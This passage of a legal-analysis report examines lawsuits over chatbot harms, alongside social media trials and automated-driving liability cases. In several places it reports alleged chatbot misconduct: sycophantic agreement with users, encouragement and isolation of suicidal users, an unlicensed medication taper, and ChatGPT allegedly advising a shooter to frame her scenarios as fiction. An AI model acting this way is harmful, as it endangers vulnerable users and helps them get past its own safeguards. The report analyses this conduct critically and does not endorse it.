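In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of victim Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports her allegation that Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the murders, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. Joshi says OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

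OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that would have prevented the attack, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. That argument is about warning potential victims or the police of what a user might do. Joshi also brings a failure-to-warn claim under product law, which concerns the separate duty to tell users about a product's dangers.

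American law rarely imposes that duty on anyone without a special relationship to the dangerous person. The best-known case imposing it is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision by California's Supreme Court about a therapist whose patient had threatened a particular woman and later killed her. A Florida appeals court declined to follow it in 1991. Joshi's better argument is probably the Florida rule that Conway applied in *Garcia*, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk has a duty to control it.

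How foreseeable the shooting was depends on how one reads the logs. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously reveal murderous intent. Anyone might ask when a student union is busy. The plaintiffs have to show that the questions looked more suspicious when read together, and that OpenAI had a practical way to notice. OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defense, which Joshi says cannot shield its conduct. No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported.

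OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it didn't know of any danger before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people there and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she had opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not reporting her. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence in California. The plaintiffs still have to show that what OpenAI knew in June 2025 pointed to an attack and not only to a breach of its rules.

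Plaintiffs filed thirty new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits in early September 2026. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said they sued because OpenAI had walked out of mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

On 3 December Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in the case, ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's chat logs. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits when online services may disclose users' messages. Corley found that the company had not shown the law applied to ChatGPT. She withheld conversations about making weapons and scheduled the rest for release on 8 December.

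The ruling gives some support to the idea that lawsuits reveal what companies know, although Mother Jones magazine had already published parts of the conversations in the autumn.

Other plaintiffs were the targets of a user's delusions. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend of falsehoods, and that he then used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She asked for an emergency order that would make OpenAI block him, stop him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, 2026). Such an order could protect her sooner than damages would, but it would also restrict what he may read and write.

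### Medical advice

In the claim closest to Ruth's, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California in October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* summarises their allegations that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled their daughter's seizures, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. A Florida pastor had sued in July over advice that he says led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

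A plaintiff in a case like this can compare a written schedule with what a neurologist would have advised. OpenAI also cannot attribute the death to suicide, because she did not choose to die. It can still argue that she should have asked her doctor, or that a seizure might have killed her even on the full dose. People with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine, so the timing of her death will be important.

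### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

Public officials sued later than private plaintiffs did. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026, fifteen months after Garcia filed her complaint and nearly two years after Sewell's death. He alleged that the company had exposed children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, three weeks after Joshi filed. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes the case as the first state lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged shortcomings. Florida accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, while failing to warn of its dangers, and of aiding mass shooters. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit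 back to state court*.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, two months after a settlement between states and Meta over teenagers' use of social media. The eight states share outside lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. As evidence they cite its largely abandoned non-profit status, its unkept pledge of computing power for safety research, and the app's age rating of 12 or 13. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Montana bases part of its case on the state's privacy law. Iowa has a separate claim about autonomous agents.

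A deception claim avoids several of the problems that private plaintiffs face. The state objects to what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT, so it doesn't have to show that a chatbot is a product, and OpenAI can't attribute its own marketing to someone else. The state also generally doesn't have to prove what caused a particular death. OpenAI will probably reply that words such as "trustworthy" are too vague to be false. Any penalties would usually go to the state, not to injured families. Nine state courts will now consider similar claims against OpenAI, and they could reach different answers because the federal procedure for combining cases doesn't cover state courts.

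### Defamation

Companies have done best in lawsuits over false statements a chatbot made about the plaintiff. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a made-up accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist doubted the answer, checked it and published nothing.

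Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. She found that a reader in the journalist's position, who had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and had reason to distrust the answer, would not have taken it as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and that as a public figure he would have needed to show that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Walters admitted that he had lost nothing.

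Cason did not give chatbots general immunity. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* describes an outside brief that had warned against doing so. Someone who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's invented accusation would have a much better case than Walters. Few defamation claims over chatbots have got far. In 2024 a court sent one against Microsoft to private arbitration, and in 2025 Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its chatbot.

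The warnings that helped OpenAI against Walters may help less in other cases. The journalist in that case was sceptical and could check the chatbot's answer against the original lawsuit, whereas Sewell's mother alleges that her son could not tell that the character was not real.

### Product or service

Florida's Supreme Court has never defined "product" in a way that settles whether software is one. The legal summary it follows gives physical examples, including a car and a water heater, so Conway looked at how other courts had treated games and apps. Judges had refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a video game that a mother blamed for the stabbing of her son. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where a driver had hit someone, because the claim was that the app distracted the driver, not that its content was harmful.

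Conway adopted that distinction. She accepted Garcia's claims "so far as" they concerned the app's defects, such as missing age checks, and not the ideas expressed in it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged defects.

In California, OpenAI can rely on a 1991 federal appeals decision about *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Two people who trusted the book ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law covers the physical book but not the information in it. The court also suggested that software might be treated differently if it fails to do what its maker designed it to do, and it accepted that navigation charts are products.

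Plaintiffs have to argue that a chatbot is more like an aeronautical chart, which some courts have treated as a product, than like a book, whose contents courts generally have not. The argument works well for a missing age check but less well for a wrong drug dose, because the defect is hard to separate from the information. GPT-4o's alleged tendency to agree with users falls between these cases, since OpenAI's training produced it but users encountered it only as words. No appeals court appears to have decided whether such a feature counts as part of a product's design or as information.

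### Speech

Character Technologies argued that courts had for decades dismissed lawsuits blaming suicides on music, films, television and games, according to teaching slides from George Mason University (2026). In 1988, California's courts dismissed a lawsuit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their 19-year-old son's suicide. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, as those works are, most claims based on what it wrote would fail.

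Conway ruled for the company on one point, holding that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a shop may defend its customers' right to buy. But she thought the company had not explained why text assembled by a language model is speech, and had only compared it with video games and social media. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered whether a platform makes any expressive choice of its own when it lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove.

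FIRE argues that Conway broke with a tradition of extending the First Amendment to each new medium. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, warns that a final ruling against First Amendment protection would deter companies from developing generative AI. The law clinic TLPC took the opposing side, telling the court that language models have no intention to express anything and generate text by statistical methods. It also argued that no judge could settle the question without evidence about how the systems work. Conway declined to decide at such an early stage, a position closest to TLPC's second argument.

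The comparison with songs is imperfect because Osbourne recorded the same words for every listener and knew nothing about the young man who died, while a chatbot writes for one person, who may have told it about a plan to die. Courts might therefore protect chatbot output in general but still allow a claim over a reply to a user in evident danger. A company that won on free speech grounds could also still face other claims, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising and offers little defence for failing to check a child's age.

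### Section 230

Conway's analysis in *Garcia* does not address Section 230 because the defendants did not ask her to dismiss the case on that ground. The case therefore settled without a ruling on whether it applied. OpenAI's defences in *Raine* reportedly include Section 230.

The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as its provider, and a provider cannot claim immunity for its own content. This helps plaintiffs because OpenAI trained the model that wrote the replies. OpenAI's best answer is that the model only responds to what a user types, using patterns it learned from other people's writing. That argument is more convincing where a user supplied the violent scenario and the chatbot repeated it back. It is weak against complaints about memory or age checks, because those features are not content.

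### Suicide as the person's own act

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, which breaks the link between someone else's carelessness and the death. Florida makes an exception for those who have custody of the person, such as a hospital with a confined patient. Garcia's lawyers argued that the company's control over its app was enough for the exception to apply. Conway rejected that argument but found that the company owed a duty because the risk was foreseeable. Her ruling covered only that duty, so a jury could still have found that the app did not cause Sewell's death.

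A California precedent helps OpenAI. In 1988 the state's Supreme Court dismissed a claim by the parents of Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old who had killed himself after counselling from pastors at his church. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to prevent a suicide or refer the person to a professional. OpenAI can argue that if trained pastors who knew Nally personally had no such duty, a software company has none either.

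The plaintiffs can answer that the pastors did not make Nally worse, while ChatGPT allegedly encouraged and isolated its users. An older California decision allows liability for a suicide when the defendant meant to cause serious distress and succeeded. This may be one reason the Raines now allege deliberate misconduct, but deciding to keep users engaged is very different from intending to distress them. The Raines would probably need internal documents to prove that intent.

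### The user's own conduct

OpenAI's reliance on its terms of use raises the separate question of how much a user's rule-breaking should count against the family. Under California law, misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and teenagers' use of ChatGPT was foreseeable. A user's fault more often reduces the award than defeats the claim. Contracts with minors are also weak because the minor can usually cancel them, as Garcia did on Sewell's behalf.

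The defence has better evidence when a user got around the safeguards. A user who falsely says a question is for a novel has deceived the system, and no company can check every such claim. But Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to describe her scenarios as fictional. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI will find it difficult to blame her for following the advice. In the shooting cases, the companies can also point to the shooter's crime, and the plaintiffs then have to prove that such an attack was foreseeable.

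### What a run of complaints proves

Some ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if the chatbot were harmless. According to the petition in the coordinated cases, ChatGPT has 67.7 million weekly users in the United States. At the national suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 9,500 of them would die by suicide each year. Some would have talked to ChatGPT beforehand, because people in distress talk to whatever is available. Twelve cases, or even a hundred, therefore cannot show that the number of suicides has risen.

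The complaints are not independent reports of harm either. Two legal groups prepared most of the early ChatGPT cases, one set of lawyers drafted the eight state complaints, and the thirty Tumbler Ridge lawsuits filed in September concern violence on a single day. A favourable ruling like Conway's can also lead to more filings even if people are not being hurt more often.

The chat logs quoted in complaints are more useful than the number of lawsuits. If the logs are genuine, they prove that the chatbot wrote those words to that person, which is evidence of how the system behaves whether or not it caused a death. Each complaint also puts the company on notice of a danger. OpenAI could say in early 2025 that it had not foreseen a case like Adam Raine's, but it could hardly say the same about a similar death in late 2026.

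The cases fit Shavell's prediction about which harms reach court. Nearly all involve a saved conversation and a death, a breakdown or a serious illness. Sewell's therapist blamed social media, and his death would probably still be attributed to it if his mother had not found the messages. Families who never looked at a chat history have no case to bring. The complaints may therefore miss real injuries, and they may also include deaths that the chatbot did not cause.

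Discovery could produce better evidence. OpenAI could compare rates of self-harm among similar users before and after it released GPT-4o, or before and after it changed its chatbot's rules on suicide. It would need to link accounts to medical or death records, which raises privacy problems. Comparing heavy users with light ones would not work, because despair may lead people to use the chatbot heavily.

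## The social media trials of 2026

Two juries decided cases against social media companies in March 2026, and a national settlement followed in August. The plaintiffs accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and its rivals of building apps that children could not stop using. No jury has yet decided a chatbot case, so these cases are the closest recent guide to how the chatbot lawsuits may turn out.

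### Design instead of content

Other people make nearly everything that users see on Instagram or YouTube, so Section 230 would usually defeat a claim that a particular video harmed a child. Plaintiffs found a way around the law in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in a car crash in Wisconsin in 2017 after driving at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Parents sued Snap, arguing that the filter encouraged speeding, and a federal appeals court allowed the claim because it concerned a feature Snap had built, not a photo a user had posted.

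Lawyers for teenagers extended the argument to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. The companies reply that these features cannot be separated from the content, because an endless feed without content would not hook anyone.

Two judges differed on which claims could proceed. Carolyn Kuhl, who manages the coordinated cases in California's state courts, let negligence claims continue in 2023 because the plaintiffs alleged that the features caused compulsive use regardless of what the videos showed, but she dismissed the strict product liability claims. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who manages the federal cases, considered each feature separately. She allowed claims over weak age checks, poor parental controls and appearance filters, but held that Section 230 blocked claims that the apps should have limited the length of sessions, shut down at night or made the feed finite.

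Her 2024 order in the states' lawsuit against Meta, published on FindLaw, let much of their consumer-protection case go ahead. The states alleged that Meta had misled the public for years about the risks of addiction. That claim, like the states' later ones against OpenAI, depended little on the argument about design.

### The K.G.M. verdict

The first plaintiff to reach a verdict was a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She sued in July 2023, saying that she had used the platforms compulsively since she was six and that this led to anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with her appearance. TikTok and Snap settled with her before trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which executives discussed how addictive their products were for children. Judge Kuhl told jurors to disregard the content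 of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found against both companies. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube contains seven questions, and the jurors answered yes to every one. The first two were whether YouTube was negligent in its design or operation, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five took the jurors through failure to warn:

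- YouTube knew, or should have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous when minors used it in foreseeable ways.
- It knew, or should have known, that users would not realise the danger.
- It did not warn them adequately.
- A reasonable platform would have done so.
- The lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

None of the jury's seven questions mentioned addiction, although headlines called it an addiction case. The jurors also did not have to decide whether YouTube is a product, so if the verdict survives appeal, the same questions would work for Ruth's negligence claim. The second warning question would be harder for her, because chatbot companies tell users that their systems make mistakes.

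The jury awarded $3 million for K.G.M.'s injuries, of which Meta owed $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000. It also found malice, oppression and fraud and added $3 million in punitive damages, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil trial.

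Six million dollars is a small sum for either company, but K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether trial for thousands of similar claims. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $18 billion. Many would win less or lose, because a jury that accepts the argument about design must still decide what caused each plaintiff's illness.

### New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. His investigators had created a profile for a fictional 13-year-old girl, which soon attracted sexual material and approaches from adults. On 24 March 2026, after a six-week trial, a jury took less than a day to find that Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in all, which implies 75,000 violations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children testified that Meta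 relied so heavily on AI moderation that it sent large numbers of useless "junk" reports, making crimes harder to investigate.

A second phase, without a jury, dealt with public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably harms the health or safety of a whole community. On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health, bringing the total to $942 million (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) says that $420 million of the fund is for treatment, and that Meta must try to build a model within two years that better spots users under 13.

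The argument about Meta's product design won money in New Mexico, but Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused to order changes to the company's algorithms because he thought Section 230 and the First Amendment might forbid such an order.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked company research on teenagers and Instagram. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office helped lead a multistate investigation that year, and dozens of states sued in 2023. Their claims relied heavily on Meta's internal research, according to the privacy group EPIC, and the states obtained that research through discovery. As with tobacco, the leak came before the court-ordered disclosure.

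Four of the states went to trial against Meta in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later the company settled with the District of Columbia, three territories and every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the total for the two agreements at roughly $18 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal spared its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from testifying.

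The judge approved the agreement the same day for the 29 states in her case, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The agreement is a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order.

Some of the terms become stricter, and the payments larger, if Meta's rivals accept similar obligations:

| Term | Meta alone | If rivals follow |
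|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Overnight block for under-18s | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Total payments to the states | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Average over ten years | About $1.2 billion a year | About $1.7 billion a year |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the overnight block. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the other changes. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, silence notifications at night and during school hours, and offer a feed that doesn't use personal data to choose posts. It must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The settlement doesn't remove infinite scroll, one of the features K.G.M. blamed.

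According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the states will check Meta's compliance through an independent auditor, who may inspect the company's systems and internal documents. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects that the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

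The larger sum depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap. They can meet the condition by settling, by complying voluntarily under verification, or by becoming subject to a law with equivalent rules. TikTok and YouTube would also each have to agree to pay the states about $5.3 billion, according to News From The States. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* describes this payment condition as applying only to companies with annual profits above $10 billion, which appears to exempt Snap.

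Meta has a commercial reason to want this outcome, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can otherwise open TikTok. The states also have a financial interest in it, one that is unusually direct for a settlement, because suing or regulating Meta's rivals could release about $5 billion more from Meta.

*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describes some critics' concern that the concessions would have failed constitutional scrutiny if a legislature or judge had imposed them. Gonzalez Rogers's earlier rulings give that view some support. She had held that Section 230 barred claims over missing time limits and overnight blocks, both of which the settlement includes. Torrez, by contrast, complained to Fortune (2026) that the national deal is weaker than his own state's court order, which bans romantic and sexualised conversations between AI chatbots and minors.

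### What $17.1 billion means to Meta

Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025. The maximum yearly payment of $1.71 billion is 0.85% of that, or about three days' revenue. The guaranteed part is a little over two days' revenue. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, calculates that the maximum payment equals roughly ten days of profit a year.

Neither comparison shows whether the settlement will deter anyone, because that depends on how much Meta profits from teenagers' extra hours on its apps, which it does not publish. The time limits may cost Meta more than the payments if they keep teenagers off its apps, but less if parents routinely lift the limits.

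### What is still undecided

In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the K.G.M. verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the companies could repeat the trial arguments that YouTube is not social media and that the evidence extended to content that Section 230 protects. Meta also said it would appeal in New Mexico. No appeals court appears to have ruled on either case by early December 2026, so the central argument about design still rests on trial judges' rulings.

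The settlement with the states doesn't end the lawsuits by families and school districts. The districts want the companies to pay for the counselling and disruption that they blame on the apps. The schools of Breathitt County, Kentucky, were due to have the first federal trial, but their case settled before a verdict, so no jury has decided whether a school can recover such costs. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to stem the addiction lawsuits, and said, "It won't work." ComplexDiscovery listed a trial of Texas's claims against TikTok for the autumn.

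### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Many of the same people are involved in the lawsuits against AI companies. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represented K.G.M., also represents families suing over chatbots. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October had all joined the Meta settlement. Kentucky, which sued Character Technologies in January, was one of the four states in the Oakland trial. Officials in these states now know that a deception claim can survive a motion to dismiss and force a company to settle.

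The legal argument fits chatbots less well, because the company's own system writes the harmful words. This weakens the Section 230 defence, but it also makes design harder to separate from content. Kuhl could tell jurors to disregard the videos K.G.M. watched, but a judge could hardly tell the jury in Adam Raine's case to disregard what ChatGPT wrote to him, since his parents' case depends on it. Free speech is therefore likely to matter more in the chatbot trials than in K.G.M.'s.

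Some chatbot plaintiffs may find it easier to prove causation. K.G.M. had to connect years of scrolling to illnesses that have many causes, whereas the Raines can show a jury what the chatbot wrote to their son shortly before he died. But the Raines have fewer internal documents to draw on. Instagram had been running for eleven years when Haugen leaked its research, and ChatGPT had existed for less than three when the Raines sued. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers won't be able to delay their plans for protecting children for five to seven years, as social media companies could.

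K.G.M.'s case took 32 months from complaint to verdict. At that pace, the Raines would get a verdict in April 2028, although the pause in the coordinated cases could delay it. The states' case against Meta took 34 months from complaint to settlement. A settlement with OpenAI on the same timeline would come in August 2029. By then, the models that prompted the lawsuits may be long out of use. The Center for Digital Democracy already makes a similar complaint about Meta, which has built AI into its whole advertising system since the states sued.

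## Automated driving and automated decisions

Carmakers cannot argue, as chatbot companies can, that their products fall outside existing law, because the vehicle safety act of 1966 covers every part of a car, including its software. Older statutes also apply to employers, health insurers and welfare agencies that rely on automated decisions. When software began to hurt people in these fields, regulators or courts already had the power to respond, but they did not always use it quickly.

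### The order to report crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles without the agency's prior approval, and the agency looks for defects after the vehicles go on sale, so it depends on learning about crashes. In June 2021 it ordered companies working on automated driving to report crashes. The act already let the agency demand this information, so Congress did not need to pass a new law.

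The order covers two kinds of system. "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed together, but the person at the wheel must keep watching the road. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and one of these things happened:

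- Somebody died or went to hospital.
- A vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another person outside a car.
- An airbag inflated.
- A tow truck took a vehicle away, if the car had an automated driving system.

Under the 30-second window, a company must report a crash even if the software handed back control just before impact. It must also report allegations it hasn't checked, including those in a lawsuit or news story. Late or false reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

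NHTSA has eased its crash-reporting order since 2021. Companies used to have one day to file the first report, and they had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed, even if nobody went to hospital. In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, says manufacturers will "spend less time on unnecessary process". The order expires in April 2028 unless the agency renews it.

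Companies must report crashes themselves, so the resulting list, unlike the AI Incident Database, doesn't depend on journalists. But it can't show which system is safest, because companies don't report the miles their cars have driven, and a maker whose cars send back crash data automatically will hear of more crashes than one whose cars don't. Companies may also ask the agency to keep confidential the three entries an outside researcher would most want to see: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

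### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

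Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first reports to NHTSA. In meetings with officials, staff tried to play the video but did not mention what it showed. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some of those meetings. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the missing information. Cruise's chief executive resigned the following month.

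About a year after the crash, Cruise agreed to penalties for withholding information: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. It reportedly paid the injured woman at least $8 million, several times the combined penalties. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing the time and cost of expanding it and growing competition.

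The fines were tiny compared with $10 billion. The suspension cost Cruise far more because it took away the company's main market while Waymo kept carrying passengers in the same city. Officials also punished the concealment without having to prove that the car was defective, much as the Food and Drug Administration used a misleading label to seize the elixir in 1937.

### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

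McGee settled with the victims and admitted that he had been careless. The claims against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami, where the plaintiffs argued that the company had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash because he had overridden the system's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

In August 2025 the jurors put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. They valued the losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The jury did not accept that the driver's carelessness broke the link between the design and the death. OpenAI makes a similar argument about users who killed themselves. One verdict is weak evidence of a trend, and Tesla had won both earlier trials over Autopilot, in California in 2023.

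The dispute over evidence resembled those in the tobacco cases. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data the car recorded just before the crash. The Washington Post reported that an expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, and that Tesla then found a copy on its servers. Tesla called its earlier failure to find the data a mistake. The data showed the jury what the car had detected before the impact.

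Tesla appealed, and on 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the car website Electrek. That limit would cut the total from about $243 million to about $172 million. The attorneys general argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation. Five weeks earlier, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's dangers.

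Uthmeier's fundraising committee had also taken $25,000 from a political committee linked to a firm that lobbies for Tesla. The reporter who noticed the donation cautioned that the firm has many clients and that nobody can tie the money to Tesla. A Florida senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it. The bill repeats, on a smaller scale, the pattern of the gun industry's shield law, in which a proposal to protect the defendant soon follows a large verdict.

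Tesla has fared better in other cases. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal crash investigators found that a driver who killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's Texas home had pressed the accelerator to the floor. A federal appeals court undid a class action by customers who accused the company of misleading them about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company settled a lawsuit over an Autopilot death.

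### Recalls by Tesla and Waymo

The first known American death in a Tesla on Autopilot happened in Florida in May 2016. NHTSA investigated and closed the case the following January without finding a defect. It opened another investigation in 2021 after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. The recall was a software update that gave drivers more warnings to pay attention. Four months later the agency began checking whether the update worked, because crashes had continued.

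NHTSA opened two further investigations in 2025. One examined why Tesla had filed some crash reports months late. The other covered about 2.9 million cars with the more advanced "Full Self-Driving" software, which had reportedly run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. In a California case over Tesla's marketing, an administrative judge found in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, and Tesla stopped using it in the state's advertising to avoid a suspension of its sales licence.

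Waymo's recall took far less time. In September 2025 someone filmed one of its taxis driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles. Cameras on school buses in Austin had recorded many similar violations, and the schools kept reporting them. NHTSA opened another investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

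### Britain's answer to who is responsible

Before any self-driving car went on sale in Britain, Parliament decided the question McGee's jurors faced. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it is at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A company must be responsible for how each authorised car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving, but they must take over when the car signals them to.

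The company can face fines and lose its authorisation. Withholding safety information from the government is a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. A Cruise executive in Britain could therefore have been prosecuted personally. A separate 2018 law makes the car's insurer compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove a defect, and lets the insurer recover the money from the manufacturer afterwards.

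The Act would not have moved the blame from McGee to Tesla, because Autopilot requires the driver to watch the road, so it could not qualify as self-driving. The Act might have affected what he believed about the car, since it restricts marketing that suggests an unauthorised car can drive itself. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so no crash has yet tested it.

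### Whether a hiring-software company is liable

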